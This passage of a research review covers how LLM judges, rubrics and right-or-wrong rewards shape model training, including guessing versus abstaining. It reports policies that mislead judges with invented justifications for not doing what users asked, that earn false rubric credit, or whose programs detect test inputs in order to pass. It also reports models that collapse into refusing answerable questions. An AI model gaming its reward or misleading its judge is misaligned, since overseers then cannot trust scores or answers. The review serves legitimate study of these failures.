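No person compared the policies' stories. The gold judge was trained on votes on human-written stories, and it came from the same Qwen3 family as the policies and the other judges. It also gave its verdicts without reasoning, so it may share the answer-only judges' preferences. Its ratings failed to reflect how repetitive some of the stories were. In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy had the same opening line.

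The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference. In a follow-up, a much larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It chose the story from the answer-only judge's policy 42 times (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%), which Raychev and colleagues call inconclusive. The experiment is good evidence that choosing a judge by its accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead, but much weaker evidence that answer-only judges train better writers.

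#### High scores for answers that mislead the judge

Liu and colleagues got the opposite ranking in a similar experiment on general chat. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge overoptimised, although this happened later with larger judges. Policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge.

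The answers themselves were bad. The most successful policy had learned to write text that misled the judge, including invented justifications for not doing what the user asked. The researchers found this in all 100 examples they inspected, and rewriting the gold judge's instructions didn't stop it. The same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark where GPT-4.1 was the judge. OpenAI made both judges, so judges from other developers might have done better. Even so, when a gold score rises, someone still needs to read the answers to check that they are improving.

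The two experiments may conflict less than they seem. Liu and colleagues' successful reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies trained against those judges overoptimised. The fixed test would have given little warning of this, because these 8B judges scored 86.0 for agreement with the gold judge, compared with 89.3 for the successful ones, where 100 is perfect agreement.

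Reasoning is also expensive. Liu and colleagues used as many graphics processors to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy.

### Rubrics

A rubric splits quality into items that a judge can check one at a time. Someone, often another language model, writes a list of items for each prompt and gives each item a weight. The judge marks which desired features are present and which faults are absent, and the reward is

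$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{weight of desired features present} + \text{weight of faults absent}}{\text{total weight}}$$

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming a dangerous drug interaction, 3 for advising the patient to ask a pharmacist, and 2 for not suggesting a higher dose. An answer that names the interaction and doesn't mention the dose or the pharmacist scores 7 out of 10.

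Rubrics could help with both faults. Narrow questions should be easier to judge reliably than overall quality, which would reduce drift. A rubric item can also state a fact that the judge would otherwise have to know. But if the answer above also included an invented statistic, it would still score 7 out of 10, because no item covers the statistic.

#### Credit for items the answer doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weaker or a stronger judge. At regular intervals, they had three leading models from different developers check whether the policy's answers really met the rubric items for which it had just begun to get credit.

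| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the three models before training | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the later gains were false credit. The judge often accepted answers that met only part of a rubric item, implied the required claim without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without making the specific point. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, with each type making up nearly the same share.

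Scores on HealthBench, a separate health benchmark, confirmed the damage. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

#### Meeting the rubric without meeting its purpose

The result for the stronger judge is more worrying. The three leading models preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

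Mahmoud and colleagues think the decline probably came from what the rubrics left out. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. It's much harder to list every false or irrelevant thing an answer might add than to list what a good answer should mention. During training, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is a correlation from one training run per setting, so it doesn't prove that the weighting caused the decline.

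This resembles rater error more than drift. The judge applied the standard fairly accurately, but the standard hardly penalised falsehoods. A better judge can't fix that, but adding items to the standard that penalise unsupported claims might, if the judge can recognise such claims.

#### Changing the rubric

A fixed rubric also gives the policy a fixed target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30–50% of the rubric items at each training step so that the policy couldn't rely on any single item. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining items, which kept the scores comparable.

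They measured the results with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on full rubrics peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. With dropout, policies peaked slightly higher and finished near 53%, so dropout reduced overoptimisation but came nowhere near ending it. The stronger judge also graded against rubrics, so the test would miss false claims that no rubric item covered.

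Other researchers change the content of the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair flawed rubrics before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the policy's errors. The second approach is closer to collecting fresh comparisons because it can respond to faults that appear only during training.

### Which of a judge's errors spread

A judge will make some mistakes however carefully developers instruct it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of these mistakes affect a policy's answers to new questions. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and an abstention earned half a point.

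When a judge accepted a particular false answer, the policy memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Lenient judges still did harm because the policies trained with them never learned to abstain. One such policy gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for a policy trained with an answer key.

When a judge rejects correct answers to a whole kind of question, the effect spreads much further. To teach the policy to abstain, Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, and so rejected it. The judge rejected 11 of the policy's 12 correct answers to training questions about capitals of former states. After training, the policy still named present-day capitals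 but refused to answer 98% of the new questions about former states' capitals that it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

They then changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, using a grader that was about as lenient as the answer key. The policy refused 5% of the new questions when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the problem, so developers need to break refusals down by subject.

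The policy also generalized from a judge's preference for form. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, it gave longer answers to new questions as well. The same could happen with confident wording, which, like length, doesn't depend on the facts, but Yue and Vance didn't test this.

Using several judges didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. With a strict majority vote of five judges, policies still refused to answer questions about 85–95% of the former capitals they had known. The judge and the policy can also learn the same misconception from similar pretraining text. The policy will then state it and the judge will approve, with no disagreement to reveal the mistake.

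A judge's knowledge helped little on new questions. Even an answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred. Yue and Vance did about as well without a judge by rewarding the answer that most of the untrained model's samples agreed on. On a 100-point scale, this method averaged within 0.2 points of the answer key, but it did worse where the model was confidently wrong. These were small models answering short questions, and the results may not hold for longer answers.

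### Judges that can search

Without outside evidence, a judge can recognise a false claim only if it conflicts with something the judge learned in training or with the rest of the answer. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on long answers about Wikipedia topics, science and medicine. For each question, a model wrote one answer with access to a relevant document and one without. The judge had to pick the answer written with the document, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

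| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |

On the medical questions, three of the four judges did worse than chance without tools. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the answer based on the document 33% of the time. These judges probably preferred how the other answers were written. But nobody checked each answer, so some of the others may have been just as accurate.

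Search alone helped only a little. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to use tools, and it reached 91.3%. The test pairs were built in the same way as its training data, so it may partly have learned to recognise the style of answers based on a document. Still, access to evidence probably accounts for much of the difference between this judge and one of similar size trained on the same data without tools, which reached 68.0%.

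Search helps less when the judge already has good instructions. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) inserted factual errors into one of two long answers. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o identified the more accurate answer 63% of the time without search and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt that also asked it to write its own answer first, it was right 78% of the time without search and 80% with it. Human annotators without specialist expertise were right about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. Newer judges should know more than GPT-4o, but they will still need to search for recent events and obscure facts.

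Developers already use AI judges that can search to label preferences, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes using several of them for more complex comparisons. But *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a policy rewarded for verified claims can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant ones.

A judge also needs a way to respond when a search leaves it unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that rules immediately if it is confident, searches the web if it isn't, and abstains if it is still unsure. The method uses questions with known answers to set the confidence thresholds so that the judge's error rate stays below a chosen limit.

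With a limit of 20%, an 8-billion-parameter judge could rule on 7% of answers to one set of search-engine questions without searching, and 82% with searching. With a limit of 10%, it could rule on only 2%, even with searching. The search results made the judge less certain in 14–29% of cases.

If training discards the answers on which the judge abstains, the policy gets no penalty for inventing things that nobody can look up. The error limit also depends on new answers resembling the ones used to set the thresholds. Training changes the policy's answers, so developers would have to keep checking the judge against known facts throughout training.

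## Rewarding answers that can be checked, and the guessing this teaches

Verifiable rewards come from checking an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. They avoid most reward drift and rater error on tasks where a reliable check exists. But they usually give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so they train a model to guess when it lacks the answer.

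### How group-based training works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on verifiable rewards, compares several answers to the same question:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, for example eight.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
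4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

PPO uses a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

If a share $p$ of the group is correct, the average reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A correct answer therefore has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and any other answer has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For a group of eight, this gives:

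| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of any other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that question.

### What a checker can miss

Unlike a learned reward model, an answer key stays accurate however much the policy changes, but usually only the final answer is checked. GRPO normally gives every word of a response the same advantage, so if the policy reaches the right answer by way of a false statement, training reinforces the false statement too. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. R1, a reasoning model, writes out a long chain of working before it answers.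 Most of its errors came from incorrect steps in that working, and Li and Ng suspect that the cause is rewarding only the final answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) makes a similar argument, and adds that false claims can be more common in the working than in the answers.

A program can also pass its tests without doing the task. In the simplest case, it recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training also produced faulty programs that passed new tests. Adding tests makes this harder, but tests rarely cover every input.

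Correct answers to factual questions can be worded in many ways, and a rule that demands an exact match rejects many of them. Developers therefore often have an AI judge compare each answer with the key, which reintroduces a learned component that the policy might exploit. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, looked for such exploitation after training policies with a 72-billion-parameter judge. In a sample of 200 answers, the judge agreed with people 89% of the time before training and 95% afterwards, and it never accepted an answer that people rejected. This is reassuring for answers a few words long, which leave little room for persuasion, but the rubric experiments in the previous section show what can happen with longer ones.

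### Why guessing beats abstaining

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong scoring. If a question has $K$ possible answers and at least one is correct, the model's probabilities that each answer is correct must add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability of $1/K$ or more. Giving that answer earns at least $1/K$ of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. For example, a blind guess at an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

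The proof makes no assumption about how the model works, so, as Kalai and colleagues point out, it also covers models that can search. Searching reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but when it finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better than abstaining. Only a different scoring rule, such as one that gives partial credit for abstaining, changes this.

GRPO turns the incentive into a training signal. If the policy abstains in four of its eight answers, guesses in the other four, and gets one guess right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, while the three wrong guesses and the four abstentions each get −0.38. The four guesses average +0.38, so training favours guessing over abstaining even though three of the four guesses were wrong.

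If none of the eight answers is correct, every advantage is zero and the wrong guesses are not penalized. Li and Ng describe an extreme case, in which a policy that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. When a model guesses blindly at a birthday, about 98% of groups contain no correct date and have no effect, while the remaining 2% reward naming a date. This process can lower the probability of abstaining but never raise it.

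A KL penalty can limit how much training increases guessing. Suppose a policy initially guesses 30% of the time and otherwise abstains, and 20% of its guesses are right but it can't tell which. Guessing is then worth 0.2 points more than abstaining. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy guesses 76% of the time, and wrong answers rise from 24% to 61% of all responses. If only one guess in 365 is right, the same penalty holds guessing at about 31%. But some developers drop the KL penalty when they use rule-based rewards, which leaves nothing to offset even a tiny advantage for guessing.

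### The hallucination tax

The proof assumes that a correct answer exists. If a question has no answer, guessing and abstaining both earn zero, so right-or-wrong scoring doesn't directly favor either. The model could still guess on such questions out of a habit of answering that it learned on solvable problems.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on about 40,000 competition maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, using PPO rather than GRPO. They also had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems to make them unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making it ambiguous. In a manual check, about 87% of the rewrites were sound. The final test used 246 rewritten problems that people had verified, and every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it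 didn't know.

One original problem described consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, gave their average after one was erased, and asked which number was missing. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has many solutions. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Training reduced refusals in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a separate set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table shows refusal rates on two sets of unanswerable questions after training.

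| Model | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, 10% unanswerable | Factual, ordinary training | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems than the others, and began to refuse reliably when they made up 30% of its problems. Accuracy on solvable maths mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, though it fell by 10 points on one small set of competition problems. When half the problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

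The improvement on factual questions is impressive, since the added problems were all mathematical. But the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, and the solvable tests were all maths. A model that refused nearly every factual question would also have scored 99%, so the experiment can't show how well the models distinguished answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones. Shi and colleagues also counted only the exact words "I don't know" as a refusal. A model that said the problem had no unique solution would have counted as failing to refuse, so some of the apparent drop in refusals may have been a change in wording.

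Their remedy also depends on knowing which questions are unanswerable. This is easy for problems that someone has deliberately made unsolvable, but harder for ordinary questions that have an answer the model doesn't know.

### Fewer abstentions don't always mean more errors

Right-or-wrong rewards also make models more accurate, and the gain can outweigh the lost abstentions. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in a pilot study in *KARL*. They trained two models with GRPO on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into Google, and gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Before training, they prompted the models to abstain when uncertain.

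| Model | Stage | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| | After | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| | After | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

Both models stopped abstaining altogether and became more accurate. Llama had rarely abstained before training, so few abstentions could turn into wrong answers, and its wrong answers fell by 11.6 percentage points. Qwen had abstained on almost a third of the questions. After training, its correct answers rose by 14 points and its wrong answers by 18.5. On trivia and biomedical questions that the models hadn't trained on, wrong answers again fell for Llama and rose for Qwen.

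The extra accuracy seems to come from facts that the models could already recall, but only occasionally. Yang and colleagues trained three models with right-or-wrong rewards, removed test questions about facts that appeared in training, and told the models to answer without showing their working. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms across three sets of factual questions. Most of the newly correct answers had already appeared before training, when the researchers sampled each model up to 256 times. Training made these previously unlikely answers the most likely ones.

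The most useful training questions were those the model had failed in all 128 of its initial attempts. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. The model still answered some of them correctly during training, and the large advantage for a rare success reinforced those answers. A lucky guess gets the same advantage as a fact the model barely remembers, because both earn the same reward.

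Training made no meaningful difference on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that these models got right only about 4–5% of the time. The general result is also hard to reconcile with Yue and Vance's finding that even training with an answer key corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions. Yue and Vance's policies earned half a point for abstaining, which may have reduced the incentive to attempt answers they could barely recall.

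### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Much of the training behind reasoning models uses verifiable rewards for maths and code, so we might expect them to guess more. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the evidence on hallucination as disputed for models that have been through the full training process. The survey states more firmly that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain.

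Two studies that compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 reached different conclusions. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that R1 answered more factual questions correctly than V3 (28.5% against 23.8% on SimpleQA, and 79.0% against 76.8% on a trivia test). Li and Ng found that R1 hallucinated more than V3 on three other tests. Two of these included questions built around misconceptions or likely to draw false answers, and the third asked the model which of two given answers was true. Both results could be right, because long reasoning may help a model recall an obscure name but may also lead it to accept a false answer.

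Yao and colleagues measured accuracy without separating wrong answers from abstentions, so a model that began guessing instead of abstaining would score higher even if it also made more errors. In their tests, four models that first imitated worked examples and then trained on verifiable rewards all improved, while most models that had only one of these stages got worse. One model trained by reinforcement learning alone fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on trivia. This seems to be partly because such models got stuck repeating their reasoning or gave final answers that didn't match it, failures that have little to do with an incentive to guess.

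Results are more consistent when abstaining is the right response. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes over 35,000 questions with no definite answer, because they omit necessary details, rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. But both had learned by imitating written reasoning, so this doesn't directly show the effect of verifiable rewards.

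Better evidence on that point comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The imitation and DPO stages mostly increased abstention, but the final stage, which used verifiable rewards, reduced it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than their ordinary counterparts.

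| Source | Models compared | Task | How the test treats abstention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Recalling facts | Not separated from errors | R1 more accurate |
| Li and Ng | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Avoiding or spotting falsehoods | Not reported separately | R1 hallucinates more |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Tülu 3 before and after verifiable rewards | Questions with no definite answer | As the right response | Fewer abstentions |
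| Gao and colleagues | Two models before and after verifiable rewards | Recalling facts | Counted separately | No abstentions; errors fell in one model and rose in the other |

These tests mostly had models answer from memory or from the prompt. An assistant with a search engine could look up some of the facts it doesn't know, but it would still get questions with missing details.

The wording of a question also affects how often models hallucinate. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested six ordinary chat models on invented terms and events. The models treated these as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. A test that asks whether something exists will therefore find less hallucination than one that assumes it does.

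Reasoning longer when answering affects hallucination much less than the training does. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on a simulated grid world, GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8–5.0% of questions whether its reasoning was off or set to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum setting, with most of the rise coming from questions about causes.

Reasoning models often notice that a question is unanswerable and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed uncertainty in their working, then gave a definite answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes models that identify a missing premise, then invent a convenient assumption to replace it. Training a model to imitate a copy of itself that had been told to abstain improved its abstention on seven tests, after ten updates on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem.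 Reasoning training seems to leave much of the ability to recognise an unanswerable question intact, and mainly to stop the model from acting on it.

### How leaderboards select for guessing

The choice of which model to release could favor guessing even if training did not. Developers compare many versions of a model, made with different data and algorithms, and often keep the ones with the highest test scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but its instructions could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with made-up facts.

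Two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models show how misleading accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but per 1,000 questions it gives 560 more wrong answers along with 46 more correct ones, or about 12 extra errors for each extra correct answer. When told in the prompt that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower score in the first test therefore came from abstaining more often rather than from a lack of knowledge.

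Measuring only accuracy can also discourage developers from adopting a fix. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. Accuracy also fell for the other three models, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change for all four.

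### Objections to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that the whole explanation misdescribes language models, which only ever compute the next token and so don't choose between answering and abstaining. On this view, incentives can change the style of what a model generates but can't stop it from generating.

This describes the mechanism correctly but doesn't refute the argument. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and rewards can change its probability. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, changing a tenth of the training problems raised one model's refusals from 1% to 73%. The model doesn't have to deliberate about its score for this to work. The objection is stronger on where fabrications first come from, which incentives don't explain, but Kalai and colleagues trace those to pretraining.

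A more serious weakness is that the evidence about leaderboards shows an incentive but not its effect. Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The contrast between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini isn't a controlled experiment, since the two models differ in much more than their willingness to guess. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test, so a developer can resist the pressure. Only developers' internal records could show how often they discard a more cautious version of a model because it scores lower.

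## Rewarding abstention and checked facts

Right-or-wrong scoring teaches a model to guess because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. Developers can remove this incentive by penalising wrong answers or giving credit for abstentions. This works on short questions with an answer key, but it can train a model to abstain on questions it could answer. Long answers are harder to reward well, because each claim needs checking and a model can avoid errors by saying very little.

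### When answering pays

In the simplest design, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the model has a chance $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$q - L(1 - q)$$

This beats the 0 points for abstaining only when $q > L/(1+L)$.

| Penalty $L$ | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
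| 9 | 90% |

The threshold depends only on the relative spacing of the three scores. Adding $L$ to each score and dividing by $1+L$ turns them into 1, $L/(1+L)$ and 0. A penalty of 3 therefore creates the same incentive as scoring an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0.

Stating the penalty in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models maths, medical and science questions and told them that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model with that record averages about −9 points per question, compared with 0 for never answering.

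Training on the penalty changes the signal directly. Suppose GRPO, the group-based algorithm from the previous section, draws eight responses, of which one is right, four are wrong and three abstain. With $L = 1$, the average reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.70.

| Response | Number | Advantage, right-or-wrong scoring | Advantage, $L = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +2.65 | +1.98 |
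| Wrong | 4 | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| Abstention | 3 | −0.38 | +0.54 |

Right-or-wrong scoring pushes abstentions down as hard as wrong answers, while the penalty pushes them up. The right answer still gets the strongest upward push, but the average push across the five attempts is −0.32, so training favours abstaining on this question. This is the appropriate result when only one attempt in five succeeds.

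### Results with a fixed penalty

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this reward with $L = 1$. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the CRAG results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
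| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward with $L = 1$ | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the penalty gave 37 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions than the one trained without it, but 201 fewer wrong ones. On a harder subset that almost no method could answer, the penalty-trained model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards was wrong nearly every time.

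Wei and colleagues also changed the score for abstaining while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. A score of $a$ for abstaining puts the threshold at $(1+a)/2$. Raising $a$ from 0 to 0.5 moved the threshold from 50% to 75% and cut wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but correct answers fell from 56.6% to about 50.5%. They prefer a score of 0, but they judge the results by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good.

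The penalty also makes a good checker more important. When Wei and colleagues replaced their AI judge with a simple rule for matching answers, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A strict rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording. Right-or-wrong scoring then only withholds the reward, but scoring with a penalty also penalizes the correct answer.

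Higher penalties for wrong answers reduce errors, but each further reduction loses more correct answers. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty on hard competition maths. With $L = 1$, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 6.25%, while correct answers fell only from about 88.6% to 87.6%. With $L = 10$, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and correct answers dropped to about 63%, so a penalty this high is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

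Abstentions can also show which problems merit another attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to their most cautious model first, then to a less cautious one whenever a model abstained. This method reached 90.0% accuracy in maths with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, close to the accuracy of a majority vote among 16 answers.

### How abstention takes over

If a policy abstains in all eight responses to a question, the rewards are equal and provide no training signal for GRPO. A policy that always abstains can therefore keep abstaining, even on questions it could answer correctly.

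Training can reach this point quickly. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answers −1 and the abstentions +1, however small the difference between their rewards. In *KARL* (April 2026), Gao and colleagues found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominated the early training signal about when to abstain, and they call the result an "abstention trap". When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with $L = 1$ and a batch size of 64, it soon abstained on every question.

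An even smaller incentive caused a collapse in search agents, which look things up over several steps before answering. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. An agent trained from scratch with this reward abstained 99.9% of the time. Early in training such an agent rarely finds the right answer, so most groups contain no correct answer that would score higher than abstaining.

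The danger depends on how often the model is already right before training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) scored answers to multiple-choice medical questions +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and varied the score for abstaining. Before training, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen-3-4B answered 67.5%.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
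|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite abstained much more often once the threshold rose above its average accuracy. The percentages are rough because the test had only about 100 questions, but the increase is far too large to be noise. A penalty that works for one model can therefore cause a weaker one to stop answering.

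Before training, Granite abstained in only 0.03% of its answers to open-ended maths problems. Jha and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone left its abstentions at zero, because the model almost never produced one to reinforce. Fine-tuning it first on examples of "I don't know" solved that problem but made it much more likely to abstain too often.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent collapse

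We might expect a KL penalty to keep a policy that used to answer from giving up altogether. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, published in August, showed why it can fail. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question, $v$ the logarithm of the odds of answering, and $m = q - L(1-q)$ the average score from answering. In a simplified model, each training step pushes $v$ in proportion to

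$$p(1-p)\,\left[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_{\text{ref}})\,\right]$$

The term in $m$ comes from the reward, and the term in $\beta$ comes from the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference model. Both are multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so both effects are about 250 times weaker.

If every question had its own $v$, this would only slow training down. The push would stop at $v = v_{\text{ref}} + m/\beta$, the same ideal policy as in earlier sections. But a real model uses shared parameters to decide when to answer, so if most questions are hard, training on them can also lower $p$ for the easy ones. Once that has happened, the easy questions provide almost no signal for raising $p$ again.

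In this analysis, training can collapse only if answering every question loses points on average. Llama met this condition in Gao and colleagues' study because it was wrong more often than right before training. In Wei and colleagues' tests on CRAG with documents, Llama was right slightly more often than wrong, which may be one reason their training didn't collapse.

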